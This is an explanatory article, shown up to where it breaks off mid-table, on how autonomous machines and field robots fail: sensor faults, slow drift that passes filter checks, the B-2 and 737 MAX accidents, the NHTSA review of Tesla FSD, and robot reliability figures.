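# How autonomous machines fail in the field: sensors, hardware, software and enemy interference

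## How a field robot works and what counts as a failure

An autonomous machine is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, uses those readings to select its actions, and carries them out without a person steering each movement. Self-driving cars, drones that fly a route on their own and some military robots that deal with roadside bombs fit this description to some degree. A machine is "in the field" when it works outside the laboratory or factory, among weather, dirt, strangers and, in war, enemies.

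Armies have used field robots in large numbers for about two decades. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, cited press accounts that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. They judged most military robots of that time semi-autonomous at best. Their working definition of a robot is a machine that senses, thinks and acts. They define autonomy as the capacity, once switched on, to operate in the real world without outside control for extended periods, in at least some functions. A Predator drone with a remote crew counts as a robot on this definition because it handles some of its own navigation, while a remote-controlled toy car does not.

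### From sensor to motor

Engineers commonly split the thinking step into interpretation and decision, which makes a loop of four steps. An unmanned supply truck on a dirt road shows what each step needs.

The truck first senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light, usually by timing the return of its pulses) and radar, which uses radio waves. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) compares their strengths. Cameras give the richest detail, enough to tell a pedestrian from a post, but they depend heavily on light and weather, and depth can only be estimated from their images. Lidar captures three-dimensional shape accurately. Radar measures range and speed, and works well in darkness and most bad weather. The truck also tracks its own position with a satellite navigation receiver, changes in its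 motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the distance it has travelled with counters on its wheels.

The onboard computer then interprets the readings. Perception software turns a grid of pixels or a cloud of laser returns into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed, a label such as "person" or "vehicle", and usually a score for how well the data fit the label. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of where the truck is and what surrounds it. Planning software uses that estimate, the map and the mission to select an action, such as continuing, slowing down, steering left or stopping. On an armed machine, the decision whether to fire would also come at this step. Control software converts the selected action into electrical signals that operate the motors, brakes and steering.

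Power and communications support the whole loop. Batteries or a generator supply every component, so a single power fault can stop all four steps at once. Radio links carry orders to the machine and video and status reports back. A remotely piloted drone needs these links continuously, while a more autonomous one may need them only to receive its task or a cancellation.

The loop runs many times a second, and each action changes what the sensors pick up next. If the truck travels at 36 kilometres an hour, or ten metres a second, and completes ten loops a second, it covers one metre per loop. A wrong reading that lasts for one loop affects a metre of travel and probably does no harm, but one that lasts for two seconds affects twenty metres. Only the sensors have any contact with the outside world. The planning software works from a list of detected objects, so if a man standing in the road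 is missing from the list, the truck will not brake or steer to avoid him.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, arranges the three in a chain. As Possenti and colleagues summarise it, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or a whole system fail. An error is a difference between the correct value or condition and the one that the system computed, observed or measured. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and ends some intended behaviour.

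Suppose mud splashes onto the truck's front camera. The mud is the fault. It blocks light from part of the road, so that part of the image becomes a brown blur. When a woman walks into the blurred area, the perception software detects a shape but gives it a score of only, say, 0.3 for "person". Its designers set it to discard anything under, say, 0.5, so it leaves her off its list of detected objects. The list no longer matches what is on the road, and this mismatch is the error. The planning software treats the road as clear and holds the truck's speed. The failure is that the truck drives on when its designers meant it to stop for people, even though every component behind the lens worked as built.

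A fault does not always lead to a failure. If nobody walks through the blurred patch, the mud can stay on the lens for weeks without consequence, or a washer jet may clear it. The radar may also detect the woman and the fusion software put her back on the list, in which case the camera's output contained an error but the truck did not fail. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure also depends on which part of the system is being considered. The company that makes the camera would call a blurred picture a failure of its product, while the team that writes the perception software would call it a fault in the input.

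Strictly, the mud is not a fault under ISO 26262, because nothing in the vehicle's electronics has malfunctioned. Possenti and colleagues assign interference from the environment to another standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the conditions they meet. They still use "fault" for both, because both corrupt the input to perception. That broad usage suits field robots better, since the woman in the road is in the same danger whether mud or a patch of dead pixels hid her.

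### How faults behave over time, and whether anyone notices

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination of causes, which they call "synergistic". How a fault behaves matters just as much to whoever has to deal with it in the field.

Some faults are sudden, as when a stone cracks a lens. Others are gradual, as when a laser emitter loses power with age or a heading sensor drifts. Simple checks tend to miss gradual faults. For example, if a heading sensor drifts by a tenth of a degree a minute, a check that raises an alarm only when two successive readings differ by more than two degrees will never detect it. After an hour the heading is six degrees off, and a vehicle that steers by it alone ends up about 105 metres to the side for every kilometre of intended progress.

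Faults also differ in how long they last. A broken wire stays broken until somebody mends it, whereas low sun in a camera or a burst of radio interference passes by itself. A passing fault does less damage on average but is harder to trace, because a mechanic inspecting the machine afterwards finds nothing wrong. Researchers often have to create such faults to study them. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit of 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar, 26 for radar) that corrupt recorded sensor data at four levels of severity and in unbroken runs of bad frames. The toolkit also labels each frame with the kind and severity of the fault.

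Nobody attaches such labels in the field, so it matters whether a fault is announced or silent. An announced fault is one the machine detects. If the camera cable comes loose, for example, the computer registers that no pictures are arriving and puts the machine into its safe state. This is the condition its designers chose for such cases, such as stopping, landing or holding fire. A silent fault produces output that is wrong but plausible, and raises no alarm. The muddy lens is a silent fault if the software has no test for mud. The planning software receives the same empty list of people whether the road is empty or the camera could not pick anyone out.

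Silent faults are the most dangerous kind mainly because they last. Take a fault that occurs on average λ times per operating hour, stays until somebody finds it, and comes to light only at an inspection every T hours. If it is equally likely to arise at any point between inspections, it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the machine spends a fraction of roughly

λ × T / 2

of its working life in a faulty state that nobody knows about. (The approximation holds as long as λ × T is small.) With one such fault per 1,000 hours and an inspection every 100 hours, that comes to 0.001 × 100 / 2, or 5 per cent of all operating time. If the same fault announced itself and the machine stopped within a second, the exposure would be about one second in 1,000 hours. The fault is equally frequent in both cases, and the time at risk differs by a factor of roughly 180,000.

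Extra sensors do not remove the problem. Fusion can hide the effects of a degraded sensor, as Possenti and colleagues observe, but it does not in itself identify which sensor is faulty or why. The truck then keeps driving with a smaller margin than its operators think it has. The ranking has exceptions. An alarm is little use to an aircraft that has just lost all power at low altitude, because the aircraft cannot reach a safe state. But where a machine can stop, land or hold fire, most of its protection depends on a person or a system detecting the fault first.

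### The Pentagon's definition, and why attack belongs in it

The US military needs a wider definition of failure than carmakers do. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed.

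The department lists possible causes alongside its definition and states that the list is not exhaustive. Some are ordinary problems: human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, malfunction, degraded communications and coding errors. Others are enemy actions: cyber-attack, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (feeding in a false signal that the receiver accepts as real), decoys and other countermeasures. The list also includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

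The wording above comes from the 2023 version, and a newer one may have replaced it. The 2023 version took effect on 25 January of that year and replaced one from 2012. A comparison with the 2012 wording, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that the list of causes barely changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) also noted the repetition, and read the list as the department's recognition of the weaknesses of such weapons. In June 2026, the White House ordered a further update within 90 days, by early September (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for modest changes to the definitions.

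The definition goes beyond the ISO chain in two ways. It does not require a fault inside the machine, so a weapon in working order can still fail when it meets a decoy or a scene its designers never imagined. It also groups accidents with attacks, which makes sense because the two can produce similar signs on board the machine.

| Symptom | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| No satellite position | Cracked antenna cable | Jamming |
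| Plausible but wrong position | Signal bouncing off buildings | Spoofing |
| Radar reports an object that is not there | Echo by way of a second surface | Decoy or false echo |
| Contact with the operator drops | A hill in the way | Jamming |
| Computer restarts or behaves oddly | Coding error | Hostile code |

A drone that loses its satellite position initially has no information about the cause, though the right response may depend on it. If a cable has cracked, it is reasonable for the drone to fly home on its remaining instruments, and the rest of the fleet is probably fine. If someone is jamming the area, every drone in it may lose its position at the same time, and at the moment that suits the enemy best. Peacetime failure rates do not apply to jamming, because they describe chance events and an opponent acts deliberately. The department therefore requires tests against adversaries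 who adapt.

The Directive's main concern with failure is what it calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The Directive gives no number for "acceptable", but it does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. A weapon that holds fire at every doubt would therefore not satisfy the policy, which limits how far designers can rely on holding fire as a safe state.

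### Rules programmed in advance

One proposal for keeping armed robots within bounds is to give them pre-programmed ethical rules. Such a rule is fixed before deployment and permits, forbids or requires an action in a described situation, for instance "do not fire if a civilian is near". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a separate component, the ethical governor, to check each lethal action against these rules. Lin and colleagues thought it enough, for the foreseeable future, to program a robot to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Without being morally perfect, it would then behave better than human soldiers, who act under fear, stress and the wish for revenge. They warned that this might be harder than it sounds. They also called it a common misconception that robots will do only what we have programmed them to do. A working processor does execute only its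 instructions, but large teams write the software of a modern robot, no member knows all of it, and its parts can interact in ways that nobody tested, so even the programmers cannot always predict what the robot will do. Hardware can also break, and an enemy can replace the instructions. A robot can also fail while following its program exactly, as the truck with the muddy lens did when it kept driving toward the woman in the road.

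## Sensors that degrade, drift or break

Mud on a lens is one of the easier sensor faults to deal with, because anyone who walks round the truck can see it and wipe it off. Many of the other faults that Possenti and colleagues list begin behind the lens, in the mounting or in the sensor's software, where someone walking round the truck cannot see them. Their taxonomy sorts faults by root cause, because one symptom can have several causes. A lidar that no longer detects distant objects may have a worn-out laser, a dirty window or a badly set filter, and only the worn-out laser needs to be replaced.

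### Parts that wear out or break

A camera's lens focuses light onto a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells, and a small processor turns their output into a picture. A dead cell leaves a dark or bright dot in the same place in every frame. Damage to the colour filter over the cells gives the picture a false tint, and a cracked lens scatters light into streaks. Strong laser light, such as that from another vehicle's lidar, can permanently damage the chip.

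A lidar fires pulses from a laser diode and detects the returning light with a photodetector. As the diode ages, it emits less light. Echoes from dark or distant objects are the weakest, so they disappear first. The cloud of points shrinks toward the vehicle, while everything close by still looks normal. An ageing photodetector also misses echoes, and its electrical noise adds false points. In rotating lidars, wear in the mechanism slows the scan, narrows the field of view and reduces detail. Failing timing circuits drop whole frames.

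Radars without moving parts are mechanically simpler, and their hardware faults tend to be electrical and gradual. If the amplifier behind the antenna loses gain, every echo weakens together. Many radars form their beam with an array of small antenna elements, and when some of these die the radar loses both strength and angular precision. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit models the loss of strength, in decibels, as

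−20 × log₁₀(1 − f)

where f is the fraction of dead elements. With a quarter of them dead, the loss is 2.5 decibels, or about 44 per cent of the signal's power. An echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, so a radar with that loss would pick up a given object at about 87 per cent of the former range. Researchers have documented radar hardware faults less well than those of cameras and lidar. The models of failing amplifiers and antenna elements that Possenti and colleagues cite come from work on an airborne radar, which leaves open how often a radar on a truck ages this way.

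### Weather, dirt and reflections

Low sun saturates a camera, fog flattens its contrast, and condensation blurs it. Lidar brings its own light and works at night, but fog and snow scatter the pulses. In the toolkit's fog routine, an echo from distance r keeps a fraction

exp(−2σr)

of its clear-air strength. Here σ describes how thick the fog is, and the 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. The toolkit sets σ at 3.912 divided by the visibility, so when visibility is 100 metres, an echo from 50 metres away comes back with 2 per cent of its clear-air strength. The relation serves to grade simulated faults and does not predict the range of any real lidar, but it does show how steeply the signal falls. Lidar also has trouble with some ordinary surfaces. A film of water on asphalt absorbs the laser light, and the road itself vanishes from the data.

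Radar's typical error is to report objects that are not there. If an echo bounces off a metal barrier on its way back and this makes its round trip 20 metres longer, the radar places a second, "ghost" object 10 metres beyond the real one. Nearby radars can also create false targets. Water or dirt on the radome, the cover in front of the antenna, weakens the echoes from real objects.

The software that works out a robot's movement from its sensor data can also fail because of the robot's surroundings. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (Ravie, Jong and colleagues, 2026) reports that camera-based tracking can fail in overexposed scenes or near surfaces without texture, because it needs visible features to follow from frame to frame. Tracking that relies on lidar and inertial sensors can fail near reflective surfaces. This is the main argument for carrying several kinds of sensor, because glare that blinds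 a camera does not affect radar. The argument is weaker for dirt and ice, which can cover all of the sensors in one afternoon.

### Lost alignment and late data

A working sensor can still mislead if the software uses the wrong position or angle for it. Calibration measures a sensor's position, angle and internal quirks so that software can correct for them. Vibration, heat and age gradually make those measurements out of date, and a knock or a repair can do so at once. If a lidar's mounting turns by one degree, every object it reports at 50 metres shifts sideways by about 0.9 metres, and at 100 metres by about 1.7, which may be enough to put a parked car in the wrong lane. The error is hard to spot because the point cloud itself looks flawless. A misaligned radar likewise rotates all its echoes by the same angle, and temperature changes can also shift its calibration.

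Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drift especially dangerous because the vehicle keeps operating while its sensors' readings diverge a little more each week. If the camera places a pedestrian one metre to the left of where the lidar does, the fusion software may record two weak detections instead of one strong one.

The software category in the taxonomy covers only code inside the sensor, which runs before any perception software. This code can lose packets, so that half a picture or a wedge of the lidar scan is missing. It can filter too strictly and discard valid echoes. It can also deliver good data late. The toolkit simulates delays of one to eight frames. That is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera running at ten frames a second, and up to two seconds for a radar running at four. A truck travelling at ten metres a second covers 20 metres during a two-second delay, so the radar's list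 of objects describes the scene as it was 20 metres back.

How such a fault appears depends on the data the computer receives afterwards. When the toolkit simulates a crashed driver (the program that passes data from sensor to computer), the lidar and radar deliver empty frames, which a simple check can catch, but the camera repeats its last good picture. A frozen picture of an empty road passes any test applied to one frame at a time. Detecting it requires comparing successive frames or checking the picture against the wheel counters.

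### Faults that combine

Possenti and colleagues' fifth category covers faults that make each other worse. A hairline crack in a camera lens may be tolerable until it lets moisture in. The crack and the condensation then distort the image together, in ways that change by the hour. An unbalanced lidar scanner in fog produces blind spots that come and go. Heat can bend a radar's housing slightly and turn its beam, creating ghost targets that move with the temperature in a street full of reflective surfaces. These effects resemble ordinary clutter in the scene, so a fault detector tuned to single faults can miss them.

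The evidence here is weak. The researchers created the combinations by pairing single faults from their other categories, and they document no cases from the road. Their illustrations apply each fault to a single frame per sensor from one recorded drive. They did not calibrate the severity levels against sensors with real hardware damage, and they do not report how many pedestrians or cars a detector misses when these faults are present. The taxonomy is therefore a good guide to what can go wrong, but it gives little basis for judging how much each fault matters.

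### Motion, position and air pressure

The sensors that track a vehicle's or aircraft's own state fail in different ways.

The computer adds up the readings of the inertial sensors, the gyroscopes and accelerometers, to get heading, speed and position, so any constant error adds up too. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, a thousandth of the pull of gravity, makes the position wrong by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Loss of power can be worse than drift. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for fighters, described an F/A-22 whose three motion-sensing units lost power for less than a second while the pilot shut down the engines for servicing. The aircraft cannot fly when all three have failed, but no automatic warning covered that condition. Before the interruption, the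 pilot had run the self-test that would have revealed the failure, and saw no reason to run it again.

Satellite-navigation receivers correct inertial drift. They compute distance from the travel time of radio signals, so a signal that bounces off a building and travels 15 metres farther than the direct path arrives 50 billionths of a second late and makes the satellite appear 15 metres too far away. A hostile transmitter can produce similar errors. Air-pressure sensors measure an aircraft's altitude and, from the extra pressure of oncoming air, its speed. Water or dirt in their small openings makes the readings wrong, but the sensors keep producing them.

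### How a slow drift passes the rejection test

Fusion software does not accept every reading. A common design, the Kalman filter, works in a cycle. It first predicts where the vehicle should be now, from its last position and its measured motion. It then compares the prediction with the new reading from, say, the satellite receiver. If the gap between them is larger than a set limit, the filter discards the reading. Otherwise it moves the estimate part of the way toward it:

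new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The gain, K, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the filter gives the reading relative to its own prediction. Engineers often set the filter to discard any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If healthy readings scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the limit is 6 metres, and the filter wrongly discards about one good reading in 370.

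If a reflection suddenly throws the receiver off by 50 metres, the gap is far beyond 6 metres, so the filter ignores the reading and continues from its prediction. The receiver could also reach a 50-metre error by drifting half a metre at every update. With a gain of 0.2 and no random noise, the filter would then behave as follows.

| Update | Receiver's error (m) | Gap tested against the 6 m limit (m) | Error in the position estimate (m) |
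|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.5 | 48 |

Each accepted reading pulls the estimate toward the faulty receiver, and the next prediction starts from there. At each update, the filter closes a fifth of the gap between reading and prediction, and the drift adds half a metre. The gap grows until these two amounts are equal, at 2.5 metres, and then stays there however far off the receiver goes. In general, the gap settles at the drift per update divided by the gain K, so at this gain the filter accepts any drift slower than 1.2 metres per update.

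With a lower gain, the filter catches the drift sooner but takes longer to correct the errors of its inertial sensors. At a gain of 0.05, the gap would eventually reach 10 metres, and the filter begins to discard readings at the 18th update, when its estimate is only about 3 metres wrong. A tighter limit can also make the filter reject correct readings. If its prediction has drifted 7 metres off, in a tunnel for instance, a filter with a fixed 6-metre limit will reject the reading that could have corrected it. Most filters therefore widen the limit as their own uncertainty grows, which also lets through more faulty readings.

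The usual test misses slow drift because it checks each reading alone. In principle, engineers can detect the drift by testing the average of many gaps. In a healthy filter the gaps scatter around zero, and the average of 16 independent ones has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A steady gap of 2.5 metres is five times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why fusion can hide the faulty sensor

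Even a good test of the gap between reading and prediction cannot show which of the two is wrong. If the truck's satellite receiver drifts backward along the road by half a metre per update, its reading settles 2.5 metres behind the prediction. The reading settles at the same distance behind if the receiver is healthy but the wheels spin a little in loose sand, so that the wheel counters overstate each step by half a metre. After 100 updates, however, the filter's position estimate is 48 metres wrong with the bad receiver and 2 metres wrong with the spinning wheels. Switching off the receiver would remove the fault in the first case, but in the second it would leave the truck relying on the faulty wheel counts. Telling the two cases apart takes another independent measurement, such as a sighting of a landmark at a known position.

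Fusing data from cameras, lidar and radar can likewise hide a failing sensor. Many recent systems give less weight to a sensor whose data look poor and rely more on the others, so the truck's behaviour gives no sign that a repair is needed. Possenti and colleagues conclude that a vehicle needs separate diagnostic software to identify the faulty sensor. One approach in their review, by Jin and colleagues, uses the radar as a reference for diagnosing the camera and lidar, which works as long as the radar itself has no faults.

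Diagnosis tends to start from a visible symptom, and a slow fault may not produce one. Ravie and colleagues' robot compares its actual path with its planned one, and only when the difference crosses a threshold does it query a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, about the cause. Querying every four seconds instead produced 30 to 40 suspected hazards in a 40-second episode with one real cause, a precision below 5 per cent. When the robot sent queries only after a deviation, one model reached 82.9 per cent. But the causes were objects such as fans and open vents, and the prompt instructed the model to look for a physical object. Position-sensor drift that stayed below the threshold would never trigger a query, and even if it did, the model would be looking for the wrong kind of cause.

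### The B-2 on Guam

On 23 February 2008, a US Air Force B-2 bomber crashed seconds after take-off from Andersen Air Force Base on Guam. Both pilots ejected and survived, but the $1.4 billion aircraft was destroyed. Although the B-2 had a crew, its flight computers control its flight surfaces, and that morning they were using false data. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA safety briefing, reconstructs the sequence from the Air Force investigation board's published findings.

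The B-2 bomber measured air pressure with 24 sensors. During checks about an hour before take-off, three of them gave different readings from the other 21 because moisture had got into them, the board's president explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*. An error message indicated that calibration was needed. Technicians followed the published procedure to correct the three sensors, and the message went away.

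The corrections were accurate only while the sensors were wet. If moisture makes a sensor read too high, for example, calibration subtracts the excess, and the sensor then reads too low once it dries. Before take-off the crew turned on the sensors' heaters, as their checklist required. The heaters dried the sensors, but the corrections remained, so the readings became wrong. The system showed no error message because it had already left maintenance mode.

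The altimeter was now off by 136 feet, but the runway had no sign giving the field's elevation for the crew to check it against. During the take-off run, a caution light for the air data came on. The crew continued because the indicated speed was above 100 knots, the point for deciding whether to abort, and the light went out after several seconds. They were moving 12 knots slower than their instruments showed. Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, reported a false reading of 140 knots. Standard formulas suggest that the underlying error was small. In a simple system that derives both height and speed from air pressure, a reading about 500 pascals too low, or half a per cent of atmospheric pressure, would put the altitude some 136 feet too high and turn a true 128 knots into an indicated 140.

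As the bomber lifted off, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack, meaning that air seemed to be striking the wings from above, as it would in a dive. They responded by pitching the nose up 30 degrees. The aircraft was heavy, slow and close to the ground, and it stalled. The pilots ejected when the left wingtip touched the ground.

In 2006, two years before the crash, contractor engineers had recommended running the heaters before calibration to dry the sensors, but nobody wrote this into the procedure, and only some of the maintenance staff learned of it. The board's president said the crash could probably have been avoided if the technique had been passed on, according to AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008). Supervisors thought calibration was a harmless adjustment of the altimeter. To learn how much the flight controls depended on the air data, the board had to consult design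 engineers who had left the B-2 programme more than ten years earlier.

The case suggests that having many sensors is not enough protection. The three wet sensors disagreed with the majority, and the aircraft raised an alarm. The calibration then removed the disagreement but not its cause, so the fault remained and no longer triggered an alarm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic trim function, MCAS, that was meant to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply in certain conditions of manual flight. The aircraft had two vanes that measured angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight and did not compare its reading with the other's.

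On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the left angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. Mechanics had fitted the left vane shortly before the crash, and the investigators concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated it earlier. MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim software, responded to the false reading as if the aircraft were in a dangerous climb and trimmed the nose down. Each time the pilots trimmed it back up, MCAS activated again, until they lost control. The aircraft should have been able to warn its crew that the two vanes disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional cockpit display, which this one lacked.

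On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the preliminary report of Ethiopia's investigators, the left angle-of-attack vane's reading rose to about 75 degrees in under a second, while the right vane's reading stayed near 15.

Detecting the two faults would have required different tests. No airliner in normal flight changes its angle of attack by tens of degrees in under a second, so a check on the rate of change could have rejected the Ethiopian reading even with a single vane. The Lion Air vane was wrong by a steady amount from the start, like a lidar on a bent bracket, so detecting the error required comparing its readings with another source. Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes and keeps MCAS from acting when they differ too much. Two vanes are still not enough to identify which one is right, but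 the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

### Tesla's cameras and the regulator

A machine that relies on cameras needs a way to detect when they are too impaired to rely on. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's cars have one that works. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times. In mid-2021 the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to recognise when glare, dust or the like has impaired the cameras. Such software is meant to warn the driver of a fault that might otherwise go unnoticed, early enough for the driver to take over.

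NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and closed it on 18 March 2026, having listed nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), states that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses identified further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

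Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of vision from glare.

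Nine crashes among millions of cars are weak evidence of how often the detection fails. NHTSA does not state how many miles these cars drove in poor visibility, and it believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The findings are stronger evidence of how the detection fails, because the same pattern appears in crash after crash.

On the day it closed the evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it seeks a recall or closes the matter. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026). On 2 July the agency sent Tesla the 24-part *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). It requested an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", among other material, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Answers were due on 12 August,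 but NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them to 23 September (NHTSA, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) listed the engineering analysis as the latest step in the visibility case and mentioned no recall arising from it.

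## Wear, material defects, heat and electronic faults

Besides sensor faults, field robots break down because motors burn out, gear teeth snap, batteries go flat and processors miscalculate. The best-known counts of such failures cover small ground robots from about twenty years ago and are mainly of historical interest.

### How often field robots break down

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, collected data on the failures of 13 robots over two years. The robots were of seven models from three manufacturers and worked in a variety of environments. The robots' mean time between failures (MTBF), the operating hours divided by the number of failures, averaged 8 hours. Among the field robots, the platform (roughly, the vehicle without its computers, sensors and radio) caused 42 per cent of failures and the control system 29 per cent.

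Availability, the share of time a machine is fit for use, was below 50 per cent. That figure depends on repairs as much as on breakdowns, because

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

A robot that runs for 8 hours between failures is available less than 50 per cent of the time only if the average repair takes longer than 8 hours. With one-hour repairs, it would be available 89 per cent of the time.

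Two years later, *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined those records with nine other studies, for 15 models in all. One study covered the search of the World Trade Center ruins, and eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The MTBF now ranged from 6 to 20 hours, partly because it depends on what the observer counts as a failure, as Carlson (2004) points out in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*. The main cause also varied. Effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings) caused half of the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54 per cent in another, so the breakdown of causes for one fleet is a poor guide to the next. Carlson's analysis of two of the studies found that crews could fix about two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another study, 94 per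 cent of failures halted the robot's task until somebody repaired it.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives a much newer count, from a fleet of 96 robots that practised packing phones while their shared software learned from the results. In a run of one working day, 30 incidents interrupted 22 of the robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, such as a host computer running out of memory. Nine began in the hardware (chassis, joints, battery or sensors), and in the other two the robot was not ready, for instance because it was switched off. The run totalled 660 robot-hours, with one incident every 22 robot-hours and one hardware incident every 73.

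Twenty-two hours is close to the top of the range from 2005, but the figures measure different things, so they don't show that robots have hardly improved. The 96 robots worked at stations, where operators reset the task after each attempt, and none had to cross rubble or ford a stream. Their incidents include network interruptions, which a mechanic in 2003 might not have counted as robot failures. The run also lasted only one day, which is far too short to show wear.

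The two sets of figures differ most on repair. The fleet lost 8.3 robot-hours to its 30 incidents, about 17 minutes each, or 1.3 per cent of its operating time. Frequent faults caused little downtime because people and recovery software dealt with most of them quickly, whereas a robot on its own ten kilometres from its crew has only the software.

Recent combat figures hardly help to measure such faults, because armies count their losses by enemy action. On 2 October 2024 Russia launched 105 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine, of which Ukrainian forces shot down 78 and recorded 23 as "lost" to electronic warfare, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. On the night of 1 December Russia launched 110, of which Ukrainian forces shot down 52 and recorded 50 as "lost". A drone whose engine failed over an empty field would presumably be counted as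 "lost" too. Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026) gives a later Ukrainian figure, which covers only the drones that defenders destroyed.

First-hand accounts fill some of the gap. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran who spent six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team, described frequent part failures as well as jamming and lost radio signals, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*. In an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a writer who had operated a bomb-disposal robot said lost communication was the most common reason a mission failed, especially around buildings and ditches. The team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand.

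Operating hours are easier to find than failure counts. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian unit drove a single Termit ground robot for 88.5 hours in a month, over 18 sorties. The number of breakdowns is not public, but if the Termit failed as often as the robots of 2005, it had between 4 and 15 that month.

### Why good parts make an unreliable machine

A machine without backups works only while all its essential parts work, so the failure rates of the parts add up. Suppose a robot has ten essential parts, including two drive motors, a battery, a radio and a computer, and each of the ten has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 200 hours. Each part averages 1/200 failures per hour, so together they average 10/200 failures per hour, or one every 20 hours.

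If failures strike at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of t hours without one is

exp(−t / MTBF)

With an MTBF of 20 hours, the robot's chance of completing an 8-hour mission is exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent. About one mission in three would end early, even though each of its ten parts has a 96 per cent chance of lasting the mission. With the 8-hour MTBF of 2003, the robot would complete 37 per cent of such missions. To complete 99 per cent, it would need an MTBF of about 800 hours, and each part would need an MTBF of about 8,000 hours.

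The sum assumes that parts fail independently, but in the 96-robot fleet they sometimes did not. Robots 44 to 47 all stopped within two minutes because host memory ran out, and none of them returned that day. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent units at once. An operator relying on one of these robots, with the other three as spares, would have lost all four.

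### Early defects, chance and wear-out

The formula also assumes that an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. For many parts this is wrong. Engineers often describe the change with the Weibull failure rate, which gives the rate at age t as

(k / η) × (t / η)^(k − 1)

The scale η is the age by which 63 per cent of parts have failed, whatever the value of k. The shape k determines whether the failure rate falls, stays level or rises with age. The table gives failures per 1,000 operating hours for three invented parts, all with an η of 1,000 hours.

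| Typical cause | k | At 10 hours | At 100 hours | At 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects from manufacture or fitting | 0.5 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
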